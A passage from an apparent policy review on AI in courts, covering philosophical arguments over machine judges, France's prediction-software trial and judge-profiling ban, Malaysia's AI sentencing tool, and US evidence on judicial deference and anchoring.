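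The selectors would also need to know the law. Volokh admits that if programs replace human lawyers and judges, there may eventually be no retired ones left to evaluate the programs, and he expects scholars and activists to take over. Scholars and activists might know the law well without ever having had to decide a case. Better programs would displace lawyers and judges sooner, so this problem would arise sooner.

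### A judge who could be in the dock

The argument that lawmakers should live under their own rules has a more general version. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that we should keep human judges even if no practical objection to machine judges remained. In a liberal democracy, they say, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, by the same process and with the same consequences. They call this *role-reversibility*.

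Pasquale's review quotes a draft of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's article on why this matters. A judge ought to be able to say that the decision applies limits citizens have imposed on themselves, and the defendant that citizens run the process themselves. Both ought to be able to say that someone else just happens to be in the other role today. Judgment is then a form of self-government, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider valuable even if it makes decisions no more accurate.

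The article's abstract says that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The article's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors respond to the task as human beings rather than as officials, so holding a jury trial is a way to acknowledge the burden judgment places on people, even when a professional judge would have reached the same verdict.

Better drafting or accuracy can't meet this objection, because a program has no liberty or property to lose. Volokh's best reply is that if experts compare sentences blind and find the program's more compassionate, we have no reason to care that the program feels nothing, because we want compassionate judgments. This answers the claim that vulnerable judges take more care, but not the claim that self-government is valuable in itself.

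Volokh accepts that if the public regards only human judges as legitimate, that may be reason enough to keep them. He expects attitudes to soften, as they did towards in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans approved of in a 1969 poll and 60% in 1978. But people can get used to a practice that is wrong, and approving of machine judges in a poll is different from taking part in judgment.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, offers a different reply. He accepts that democratic government needs role-reversibility while humans do the judging, but argues that it serves further ends that a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, human judges who were exempt from the criminal law might apply it harshly to everyone else. A program has no privileges of its own to protect, so that danger would be smaller,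 though the people who control the program might have many privileges to protect. The reply works insofar as role-reversibility is a safeguard, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would say that it is also part of what self-government means.

Asylum cases are harder for the role-reversibility argument, because an American citizen who sits as an immigration judge will never need asylum in the United States. A defender might say it is enough that the judge could imagine having been born elsewhere. That version still excludes programs, but it depends on shared human vulnerability rather than on citizens governing themselves, since the applicant is not a citizen. The democratic argument is therefore strongest for juries and ordinary criminal trials, and weaker for some of the courts where people most want software to help.

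The argument also counts against deferring to a program. If a human judge copies its prediction, a person who could stand in the defendant's place signs the judgment but does not make it. Pasquale says that people should not be mere functionaries who gather data for more authoritative machines. The argument has little force against a judge who checks a draft decision against a prediction and remains free to ignore the prediction, because a fellow citizen decides the case both before and after the check.

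### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues against Volokh's position. He grants that a program might one day produce the same judgments as a good human judge, word for word, but argues that the program's judgments would still be defective as legal decisions.

His thought experiment develops an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict the closing figures on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without seeing any brokers or bids. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which predicts future texts from patterns of words in existing ones. In their own universes, the Martian and the monster can each predict exactly what any human judge would write, so people give them the judges' jobs.

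Suppose the Martian and the monster each order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's true answer is that particles and forces were arranged so that a human judge would have printed this order, and the monster's is that certain patterns of words occurred with certain frequencies. Neither answer is a reason why Tom *ought* to pay, so he could reasonably leave "with a chuckle" and keep his money. A human judge who cites a rule, even a bad one, at least offers the kind of reason that could justify the order.

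The defect is harmless in other kinds of work. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist relies on correlations too. It could even write a newspaper's book review, since the editor doesn't need to know how the review was produced. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a court is different because we expect judges to reach the right result for the right kind of reason.

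He then extends the argument to all artificial intelligence that works from data. Because such systems produce their outputs from correlations, he argues, progress can only improve their forecasts of what people would decide. His example is work by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues on social media moderation. People are less likely to say that a post breaks a rule against hate speech than to say that it contains hate speech. A program trained on judgments about rule-breaking therefore matches human moderators better than one trained on descriptions of what posts contain. In Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view, the better program still only predicts what a moderator would do.

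Volokh had partly anticipated this. He says an artificial judge should give reasons that support its decision, and deliberately avoids saying it should explain how it reached that decision. He imagines Judge Hal, which applies programmed rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, he would choose Robby. He adds that human judges often can't tell why they believed a witness, and put together an explanation afterwards.

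Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that someone could attach good reasons to a decision however it was made, even one based on the arrangement of the planets. He adds that the law often permits more than one result. The chosen result is then right partly because the court reached it by a defensible process, which means weighing reasons. A court that relied on correlations could not claim this. If a human reviewed each decision afresh, the program would be redundant, but he suspects that overworked reviewers would often just approve its text.

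He also rejects the comparison with human brains. Judges reason consciously, and needing neurons to do so doesn't mean they lack reasons. If humans never actually decided for reasons, that would discredit human courts, but it wouldn't support artificial ones.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument succeeds against the outcome predictors that Bex and Prakken discuss. A correlation between a judge's name and a denial of asylum gives the applicant no reason to accept the denial, however accurate the correlation is. This supports the ban on deferring to predictions, but it gives little reason to object to a judge who only rereads the file when a prediction differs from their decision.

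The argument has several gaps when applied to a program that writes its own judgments. One is that juries give no reasons for their verdicts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and sketches some replies, such as that juries find facts or that each juror has private reasons, but he accepts that he may have to limit his case to trials without juries.

His standard is also very low, as he stresses. A decision meets it if any rule, precedent or other value forms part of its basis, and he allows in a footnote that even a tyrant's whim qualifies. A court could therefore meet the standard by obeying a whim, while a program that always reached the same decisions as a good judge would fail it. Deciding for a reason is not worth much unless the reason also has to be good.

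A legislature might satisfy the standard in another way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that traffic lights raise no difficulty, because the law itself requires drivers to stop and the light is only a fact the rule refers to. But a statute could also require parties to pay whatever an approved program awards. Tom would then have a rule requiring him to pay. To exclude this, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to demand reasons about the merits of Tom's case, which is more than his stated standard requires.

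The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the monster to every possible program. Ebrahimi Afrouzi maintains that an artificial system that seems to decide something is really predicting what humans would regard as right. That isn't true of all systems. A chess program that learns by playing against itself looks for winning moves, whether or not a human would play them. Language models can write out an argument before stating a result, so the result may depend on the argument.

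He would answer that correlations still produce every step. Yet he defends human judges by pointing to a level of conscious reasoning above the neurons, and he grants that machines might be conscious, understand what they write and even reason morally. So he needs a strong reason to deny that a program could have a similar level. His reason is that algorithms reduce to the electronic activity in their circuits, while human reasoning does not reduce to neurons. But the same algorithm can run on very different circuits, and philosophers commonly argue that thoughts do *not* reduce to neurons because the same thought can occur in very different brains.

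For programs that write judgments, then, the objection may be partly testable. An examiner could change the legal rule in a case, leave the facts alone, and see whether the result changes as the new rule requires. The examiner could also change an irrelevant detail and see whether the result stays the same. A program that passed many such trials would be responding to the law in at least one important sense, though Ebrahimi Afrouzi could still deny that it decides *for* legal reasons. Volokh's panel would not detect whether a program responds to the law in this way, because its members read only the finished opinions. His test needs these trials even on his own terms, since a program whose results don't depend on its stated reasons could fail unpredictably in cases unlike those the panel saw.

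Keeping human judges also has a disadvantage, mainly for people who can't afford lawyers or endure long delays. Volokh expects programs to make justice cheaper and faster for them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that full dockets result from a political choice to underfund the courts, so nobody has to choose between backlogs and machines. This is a fair criticism of governments, but it doesn't help someone who has already waited two years for a hearing.

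Arbitration would let some of these people choose whether a program decides their case. Two businesses that agree in advance to accept a program's ruling have given each other a reason to comply, whatever goes on inside the program. A criminal defendant has made no such agreement, and consumers may have agreed only because a company's standard terms left them no alternative.

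## The French appeal courts' trial of prediction software and the ban on profiling judges

France has tried prediction software in working courts and made one kind of prediction about judges a crime. Both steps followed a 2016 law that made free electronic publication of court decisions the rule, which would give software companies a huge supply of judgments to analyse.

### The trial at Rennes and Douai

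In late 2016 a French start-up won a public prize for a tool that calculates how much compensation courts award. The next spring, judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested its program, Predictice, for about three months. The trial left out criminal cases.

Accounts differ on who wanted the trial. The justice ministry's answer to a senator in December 2017, reproduced in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2022), credits judges at the two courts who were keen to take part. The *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019), from the Council of Europe's justice-efficiency commission (CEPEJ), says the ministry took the initiative. For *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence* (2019), Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed people at one of the courts and gave the software the pseudonym "PréviCompute".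 They describe a manager at the company who pushed for the trial, a court president who backed it, and a call for volunteers. These accounts are compatible, and none describes the trial as starting with judges looking for help with a particular problem.

The ministry gave the company access to an internal database of appeal judgments that the judges could already search free of charge. The software analysed the sums the two courts had awarded and showed how awards in similar cases varied from place to place. The stated aim was to reduce excessive variation between courts and so promote equality before the law. For example, a judge setting compensation for an unfair dismissal could compare the figure she had in mind with the usual one.

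The ministry concluded that the software needed considerable improvement and, as it stood, offered judges nothing that their existing research tools did not. CEPEJ reports the same conclusion and a more serious fault, which is that the software confused words that merely appeared in a judgment with the reasons that decided the case. Some of its results were "aberrant or inappropriate". To take an invented example, a judge might mention an employee's long illness only to say that it made no difference to the award. A program that counts words could still link illness to the size of awards.

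Regional averages can mislead even when the software reads every judgment correctly. Suppose two courts both award €5,000 for a minor injury and €50,000 for a serious one. One court hears 80 minor cases and 20 serious ones, so its average award is €14,000. The other hears 50 of each, so its average is €27,500. The second court looks almost twice as generous, although a victim would receive the same sum for the same injury in either. CEPEJ warns that the characteristics of an area, rather than the behaviour of its judges, may explain why its awards are higher.

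The trial is weak evidence about prediction in general. Neither the ministry nor CEPEJ reports an error rate, a number of cases, or a comparison of awards made with and without the software. Xavier Ronsin and Vasileios Lampos, who led the study attached to the Charter, also had some involvement in what they were assessing. Ronsin headed the Rennes appeal court, and Lampos had co-written the 2016 paper on predicting Strasbourg judgments, whose method the study criticises. The ministry assessed one early version of one product, so a better product could reverse its verdict. The trial gives courts a reason to test software before they buy it, but it does not show that judges should never consult a prediction.

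### What the judges did with the software

Licoppe and Dumoulin spoke to four judges, about half of those who took part at that court, and twice to the company's project manager. The manager's first meeting with the judges went badly. One judge greeted him with the words "the nightmare has arrived", and the court's computers were so old that many judges saw only a degraded version of the program. He had expected the lively group discussion he was used to at private firms, but the judges worked alone, as they usually do. Most were still curious about the software. All four interviewees lost interest after trying it, because it returned too many irrelevant results and did not let them search by the criteria they wanted.

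These judges already had ways of keeping their decisions consistent. One had written templates for simple, repetitive cases. Judges in the employment chamber used a spreadsheet to get a suggested compensation figure for unfair dismissal, based on the employee's age and length of service. A group of judges from several courts had drawn up a reference table for physical injuries, which the national school for judges now teaches. One judge said the judges had not waited for a software company before trying to harmonise their decisions. Bex and Prakken ask for software to be compared with how judges perform now, and that comparison would therefore have to include these tools.

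The judges first used the software to look up their own records, and several compared themselves with the average. The manager recalled one judge who checked a colleague's figures, nudged him and reminded him that she had told him he was below average. All four judges mentioned such comparisons and said that these made them answerable for their decisions, to each other and to outsiders. One thought that judges in lower courts, who handle many kinds of case, might find it harder to resist following the average than specialised appeal judges would.

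A joke between colleagues is weak evidence, and nobody showed that any judge changed an award because of it. Still, these judges immediately compared themselves with the average, though no rule required it. If judges treat the average as a standard without being told to, an optional check on drafts may not stay optional in practice.

French judges had already argued about this over the injury table. Some court presidents opposed giving it to lawyers, because a judge would be "locked in" by the tool and blamed for not applying it. Supporters of publication eventually won, mainly because parties who know what to expect can settle without a trial. Courts do not have that choice with commercial software, because companies sell it directly to lawyers and insurers. One of the judges thought this could help injured people, because insurers had tended to offer less than courts awarded in similar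 cases.

Some supporters of the technology expect it to make judges conform and do not see this as a drawback. The article *Les juges et la justice predictive* (2022) says that systematic use of such tools will probably make decisions more uniform. It adds that judges will have to give fuller reasons, partly to explain why a decision differs from the usual one in similar disputes.

### The 2018 Charter

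CEPEJ adopted its Charter in December 2018, before there were binding European rules on the subject. It sets out five principles for those who build or use software that processes court decisions. The fifth, "under user control", is that judges should always be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and need not follow it if the particular case calls for something else. Litigants should be told if artificial intelligence has processed their case, and should be able to object and have a court hear them directly.

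This principle alone would let a judge read a prediction and give it some weight, as long as she was not obliged to follow it. The study attached to the Charter is more critical and rejects the term "predictive justice" as misleading, because the programs do not reproduce legal reasoning. An appendix sorts uses of the technology by how acceptable they are.

| Category in the Charter | Examples |
|---|---|
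| To be encouraged | Better searches of case law |
| Possible, with considerable precautions | Compensation scales, online dispute resolution |
| Only after further research | Anticipating court decisions, profiling judges |
| Only with the most extreme reservations | Profiling defendants, the "quantity-based norm" |

The "quantity-based norm" means giving each judge all the other judges' decisions and trying to tie her next decision to them. The Charter says courts should reject this, because a large number of decisions "cannot add to or act in place of the law". French judges must settle disputes according to the applicable rules of law. The study argues that if they also had to justify each departure from a statistical trend, they would be applying the trend as well as the law. It raises the question of whether this would be "tantamount to removing them from office".

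The study also points out that counting decisions ignores the hierarchy of courts. A hundred judgments from lower courts would outweigh one from a supreme court, and the supreme court might then have to explain why it disagreed with the majority. Developers could give higher courts more weight, but they would then be deciding how much authority each court has, which is a legal question.

Another objection is that a judge who goes against a prediction takes on more responsibility than one who follows it. CEPEJ expects judges to be reluctant to take on that responsibility where they face election or have little protection from disciplinary action. It adds that where judicial independence is already weak, the government might keep track of judges who depart from the norm.

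The Charter therefore supports the ban on compulsory checking but is more lenient about voluntary use. It would encourage giving judges detailed statistics on their own work to help them decide, as long as the figures are purely informative and only the judge sees them. Medvedeva and McBride go considerably further than the Charter and would rule out voluntary checks too.

Some of the study's technical criticism is out of date, since language models now write legal arguments. Its objections about hierarchy and pressure on judges still apply because they do not depend on how the software works.

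### A crime to predict a judge

Publishing every judgment also raised the question of how judges' names could be used. CEPEJ describes how companies used the names of presiding administrative judges to calculate, for each judge, how often appeals against orders to leave France failed. Some commentators took the figures as proof of bias. CEPEJ responds that a court next to a large detention centre hears different cases from one that rarely deals with expulsions. The presiding judge's name also reveals little about a decision made by a panel.

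Pommedeterresautee, who developed SupraLegem, a website that analysed such decisions, later wrote in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that an official inquiry led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet had identified the profiling and scoring of judges as the main danger. The inquiry's report of January 2018 recommended transparency, light public supervision and certification for "predictive" tools, according to a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

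Parliament made it a crime to profile judges. *Amendement no CL721* (Forteza and Belhamiti, 2018), a first attempt to restrict the reuse of judges' names, did not pass. Later that month the Assemblée adopted a broader text, *Amendement no 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). The ban became Article 33 of a justice reform act, *LOI no 2019-222 du 23 mars 2019* (Journal officiel, 2019). It forbids anyone to reuse data identifying judges or court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their real or supposed professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same penalty as for collecting personal data unfairly. Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that would show, for instance, that one judge is harsher than another or sides more often with women than with men.

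The ban applies to data that identify a judge, so it does not cover a program that ignores who the judge is. A company may still predict what the Douai appeal court will award, and a judge there may read the prediction. The law mainly protects judges from people outside the court and hardly limits how judges use predictions.

Deputies from Les Républicains, the conservative opposition, challenged the act in their *Saisine du Conseil constitutionnel* (2019). They argued that knowing more about how judges decide would put litigants on a more equal footing, so the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban in March 2019. It said parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing their court strategically, either of which could disrupt how the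 courts work. It found no unjustified distinction between litigants and no breach of fair procedure. It also declared the ban compatible with all other constitutional requirements, but gave no separate reasons on the freedom of journalists or researchers to study judges.

CEPEJ notes that claimants in French press and privacy cases have been known to choose the court that seems to award the most. Expensive profiling software would give rich litigants a further advantage. People could also combine a judge's rulings with posts on social media to allege political or religious bias. A judge who expects this may avoid unpopular decisions even when the law requires them.

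Critics of the ban can reply that lawyers have always compared judges informally. A large firm that appears before the same judges every month knows their habits, but someone with a single case does not. Banning public statistics preserves the firm's advantage and makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a judge treats some litigants worse than others. Other systems have different rules. In Switzerland, where judges are elected, publishing their names helps hold them to account. The Strasbourg court lets people search its judgments by judge but does not allow statistics on individual judges.

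The concern about pressure justifies some restriction, but the French wording is very broad. It covers any analysis that has the effect of comparing judges, whatever its purpose, and has no exception for research. A study like Auerbach and Sobel's comparison of New York asylum judges would be legally risky in France if it relied on the published names. CEPEJ mentions the narrower option of letting courts or authorised third parties analyse the names outside the open database. That would reduce the risk of public rankings and still allow checks for bias, though the public would have to trust the courts to authorise critical researchers.

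### DataJust

A year after the ban, the justice ministry began its own project on compensation for physical injuries. Decree no. 2020-356 of 27 March 2020 authorised it for two years to process personal data from appeal judgments of 2017 to 2019 to develop an algorithm called DataJust. The algorithm was to list the amounts that parties requested and offered, and courts awarded, for each type of harm. The ministry wanted to use the results to evaluate policy, draw up an indicative compensation table, help victims and insurers settle, and inform judges ruling on such claims.

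Opponents asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to annul the decree, but it rejected their challenges on 30 December 2021. The ministry still abandoned DataJust in January 2022, because it concluded that a sufficiently reliable algorithm would take more resources than it could commit.

DataJust was easier to defend than a program that predicts who will win. Pain and the death of a relative have no natural price, so judges need some reference point when awarding compensation, and they had already made their own. Under the Charter, compensation scales are acceptable if their makers choose a relevant sample of judgments and identify what caused the differences in awards. The parties should also know which decisions went into a scale, so that they can dispute it before the judge.

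The algorithm's task is demanding partly because it has to find facts such as an injured person's job in judgments that different courts write in different ways. Two people with the same broken leg can lose very different amounts if one of them is a roofer. CEPEJ also warns that a scale judges follow tends over time to reflect only itself.

### The Cour de cassation's 2025 study

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, has since taken a different approach from the 2017 trial. In a 2025 report, a working group of the court examined possible uses of artificial intelligence one by one. It heard about twenty people, including ministry officials, legal professionals, scientists, publishers and representatives of CEPEJ, and surveyed what foreign supreme courts were doing. It also relied heavily on the court's own experience with the technology. The judges at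 Rennes and Douai, by contrast, had received a finished commercial product and had to find out whether it was useful.

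## Sentencing recommendations in Malaysia and how judges respond to machine advice

Since February 2020, some courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on the island of Borneo, have used software in criminal sentencing. Magistrates and judges enter the details of a case and receive a recommended punishment. They are free to depart from it, so their sentences give some evidence of whether judges defer to a prediction when they don't have to.

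### How the tool works

Sarawak Information Systems, a firm owned by the Sarawak state government, developed the tool with the judiciary. The program learned from sentences that courts in the two states passed between 2014 and 2019, and at first it covered only drug possession and rape. It is therefore an outcome predictor, although the courts call its output a recommendation. According to SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders*, a magistrate in the first cases entered the defendant's occupation, marital status, age and previous convictions, and the weight of the drug. Chandran's (2022) *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* reports that the firm removed race from the variables to reduce bias. Race could still affect the output indirectly, because a variable such as occupation can be correlated with it.

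The tool gives the magistrate a recommended sentence and a percentage. In the first case, it recommended ten months in prison with a calculated probability of 54.31% (Daud, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System*). That percentage is hard to interpret. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise about how the tool worked from what the judgment disclosed. They discuss two standard methods: linear regression, which estimates an amount such as a number of months, and logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome such as prison.

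Daud's description suggests that the percentage is the probability of prison rather than a fine. If so, the program rated prison only slightly more likely than a fine, and a magistrate who remembers just the "ten months" misses how close the forecast was. But the percentage could also be the probability of a ten-month sentence. That would be a fairly confident forecast, since a court could choose many other lengths. A magistrate who doesn't know which probability the figure represents cannot sensibly give it any weight.

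The courts wanted the tool mainly for consistency. David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said courts everywhere face complaints that one offender gets a year in prison while another gets only a fine, and he promised that the machine would achieve consistency (SoyaCincau, 2020). The courts also wanted speed. In GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, a later Chief Judge, Abang Iskandar, says a judge takes at least an hour to read the earlier case files, while the program takes a few minutes.

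### The first cases and the constitutional objection

New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) describes two drug cases in which a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, used the tool on 19 February 2020. Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, had possessed 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool recommended ten months and the magistrate imposed twelve. The other defendant, aged 26, had possessed 0.16 grams, and the magistrate imposed the nine months the tool recommended. Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence, which may explain why the tool recommended a longer sentence for him despite the smaller amount.

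Hamid Ismail, the lawyer for both men, objected in Modili's case, saying the court should "confine its mind to materials available in the court". He accepted that the magistrate could decide whether to use the tool, but feared that it would affect the court's thinking. The magistrate answered that the tool would aid the decision, using data based on both sides' arguments. That answer covers the facts of Modili's case, but it does not address the past sentences in other people's cases that the recommendation drew on.

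The defence also relied on two articles of Malaysia's Federal Constitution. Article 5(1) forbids depriving anyone of liberty "save in accordance with law", and Ismail later pointed out that the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for artificial intelligence in the courts. Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law. The tool's supporters could also cite Article 8(1), since they want the tool so that similar offenders get similar sentences.

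The magistrate went ahead because the recommendation was only a guideline. The court read it to Modili and explained the system before accepting his guilty plea a second time. Wong said that defendants could change their plea once they knew the likely sentence. It is reasonable to give defendants a forecast before they choose a plea, but the court read Modili a recommendation of ten months and then sentenced him to twelve.

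On appeal, the High Court cut the sentence to six months. Daud notes that the court gave no reason for the reduction and did not address whether the tool was constitutional. Wong had said at the outset that nobody would know this until someone tested the tool in court.

### How often judges depart from the recommendation

Chandran reports that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, analysed cases from the two states and found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of them. In some of the others, judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and in some they gave harsher ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent. Chandran does not give the number of cases.

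The Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), a survey of artificial intelligence in the country's criminal justice system, describes two later cases. The table lists them with the first two.

| Court and year | Offence | Recommended | Imposed | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kota Kinabalu, 2020 (Modili) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Cut to 6 months |
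| Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possessing 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | None reported |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| Sandakan, 2025 | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

In the Sandakan case, the defendant argued on appeal that the ten-month sentence recommended by the tool was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had correctly applied the principles of sentencing and considered everything relevant. That is the right test if the magistrate reached ten months independently, but it does not show whether the magistrate would have chosen ten months without the tool.

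The one-third figure has the same limitation. A judge who imposes the recommended sentence may have deferred to it or just agreed with it, and one who departs from it may still have moved towards it, for example by giving 12 months instead of the 18 they first had in mind. The figure does show that these judges did not treat the recommendation as binding.

A judge who departs from a recommendation based on past sentences can also count the same factor twice. Modili's magistrate added two months partly because drug cases were so common in the area and partly to warn would-be offenders. But the tool had learned from sentences passed in Sabah and Sarawak, and the earlier judges may have raised those sentences for the same reason. If so, the magistrate counted deterrence twice. An example from Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, raises the same problem. He said that only a human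 judge could recognise the aggravating factors when a serial thief is charged for the eleventh time (Malay Mail, 2025), but previous convictions are among the tool's inputs, at least in drug cases. His other example, someone who steals to feed a hungry baby, is better because motive is not among the listed inputs.

### From two states to the rest of the country

In July 2021 the office of the Federal Court's chief registrar announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia would use the system too. *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers* (Mohanakrishnan, 2021) reports that it would cover 20 offences in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam from 23 July, 30 offences in a second phase, and further recorded offences by April 2022. The Malaysian Bar complained that it had not received the guidelines and that criminal lawyers had no chance to comment. Purshotaman Puvanendran, a criminal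 lawyer who supported the change, replied that prosecutors already tell the court about sentencing trends and that the tool only makes this faster.

The comparison with prosecutors is partly fair. When a prosecutor cites earlier sentences, the defence can answer that those cases were more serious, but a recommended range does not show which cases produced it. The Blavatnik School of Government also reports that the recommendations used on the peninsula came from sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur therefore saw how courts on Borneo had punished similar offenders, under local conditions that might not apply on the peninsula.

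The expansion seems to have stalled. In April 2022 a spokesperson for the Chief Justice said the courts were still testing artificial intelligence. In December 2025 the Chief Justice said that magistrates and judges of the higher Sessions Court were using the tool in Sabah and Sarawak and were "not bound" by it. A Kuala Lumpur court had used it in 2021, but he said the judiciary was still exploring its use in the peninsula.

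As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically for artificial intelligence in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges who use it. According to The Star's *Gobind* (2026), the government expects to introduce a general AI bill in early 2027 that would require testing and human oversight of high-risk systems. The Blavatnik School of Government found no provisions on criminal procedure in the publications on the bill that it examined.

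### What American studies show about deference

Better evidence on how judges respond to software comes from risk assessment tools in the United States. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, mostly from 2010 to 2025. Their concern is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice when other information should also count. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override the advice, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance.

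The strongest study they describe is a field trial with 1,891 cases, the first randomised trial of machine advice in real courts. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant on nine factors before trial. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. The advice did not significantly change the rates of false positives or false negatives for reoffending, across gender and race.

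Neither number measures deference directly. Some of the 70% must be cases in which the judge would have decided the same way without the advice. The error rates show whether decisions improved overall, but they could stay the same even if the advice changed many decisions. If the advice made 20 decisions in 1,000 better and 20 worse, judges would have deferred in all 40 with no net effect on errors. The trial is good evidence that this tool didn't help much, but weaker evidence that judges ignored it.

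It was probably better that the judges didn't always follow the tool's recommendations. In a 2025 analysis of the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared those recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. The tool had higher rates of misclassification and false positives, so following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often.

Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and its influence declined over time. This is evidence against the fear that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves as they get used to a tool. But the Virginia judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool recommended, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias. A simulation suggested that following every recommendation would have shortened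 sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on pretrial release. Some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict misconduct before trial. Judges who often override the advice are therefore not simply deferring to it, but the quality of their decisions depends on why they override it.

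Other evidence is less reliable. Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after courts adopted risk assessment. At that ratio, an incarceration rate of 50% would fall to about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's.

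### How far this applies to predicted outcomes

A judge can accept that a defendant has a high risk score for reoffending and still choose a short sentence because the offence was minor. An outcome predictor supplies the sentence itself, so following it takes less work. Rejecting its answer also means departing from what colleagues have done, which may be less comfortable than disagreeing with a risk score. For both reasons, judges might defer more to outcome predictors than these studies indicate. The Public Safety Assessment is closer to an outcome predictor, because judges in the trial saw a recommendation as well as a score.

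Judges may also have had good reason to give these tools little weight. In a systematic review of six pretrial tools, the usual measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges' low deference to mediocre tools is weak evidence of how they would treat a much more accurate program, or one that writes a fluent draft judgment.

One study in the review did involve an outcome predictor, and its result favours the machine. Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail decisions with the recommendations of algorithms. They also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, and in simulations the model's decisions reduced crime more than the judges' did. A likely reason is that the model kept the judges' general pattern but dropped some of the noise that factors such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue add to individual cases.

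This weakens the argument that a program trained on judges can never do better than judges. But the law in that setting required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again, so the researchers could compare the program and the judges against an outcome outside the court. Bail under such a law is close to pure forecasting, whereas no later event shows whether Modili should have received six, ten or twelve months.

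### Anchoring

The number of months raises another problem, *anchoring*, which is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even if it's irrelevant or wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several controlled experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed this tendency. They also cite a study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used human calculation errors in sentencing guidelines as a natural experiment, since such errors change the recommended sentence without changing anything about the offender. The study reported evidence consistent with anchoring.

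This evidence is closer to the Malaysian tool than most research on risk scores, and it is less reassuring. A judge can override a recommendation and still be anchored by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, uses a measure that separates the two. Each participant makes an estimate alone and then another after seeing the program's prediction. For a judge, let D be the draft sentence, A the program's advice and F the final sentence. Reliance on the advice is then

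R = |F − D| / (|F − A| + |F − D|)

Suppose a judge drafts a sentence of 18 months, sees a recommendation of 10 and settles on 14. The judge has moved 4 of the 8 months toward the recommendation, so reliance is 0.5. It would be 0 if the judge had stayed at 18 and 1 if the judge had adopted the 10. Court records would still list the case as an override, because the final sentence differs from the recommendation.

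Nobody can calculate this for the Malaysian cases if magistrates see the recommendation before settling on a sentence, because there is no independent draft to compare. This is an argument for having judges draft a sentence before they see the recommendation, since researchers could then measure how far the sentence moved. They still couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement without knowing the correct sentence. The pathology study needed known correct answers because it counted automation bias only when the first estimate was right and both the program and the revised estimate were wrong.

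Even a careful trial may not show how judges would behave in everyday use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to a score as depending partly on the experiment's design, including which cases come with a score. If so, judges who see a score in half their cases may respond differently from judges who see one every day.

### Laziness and pressure

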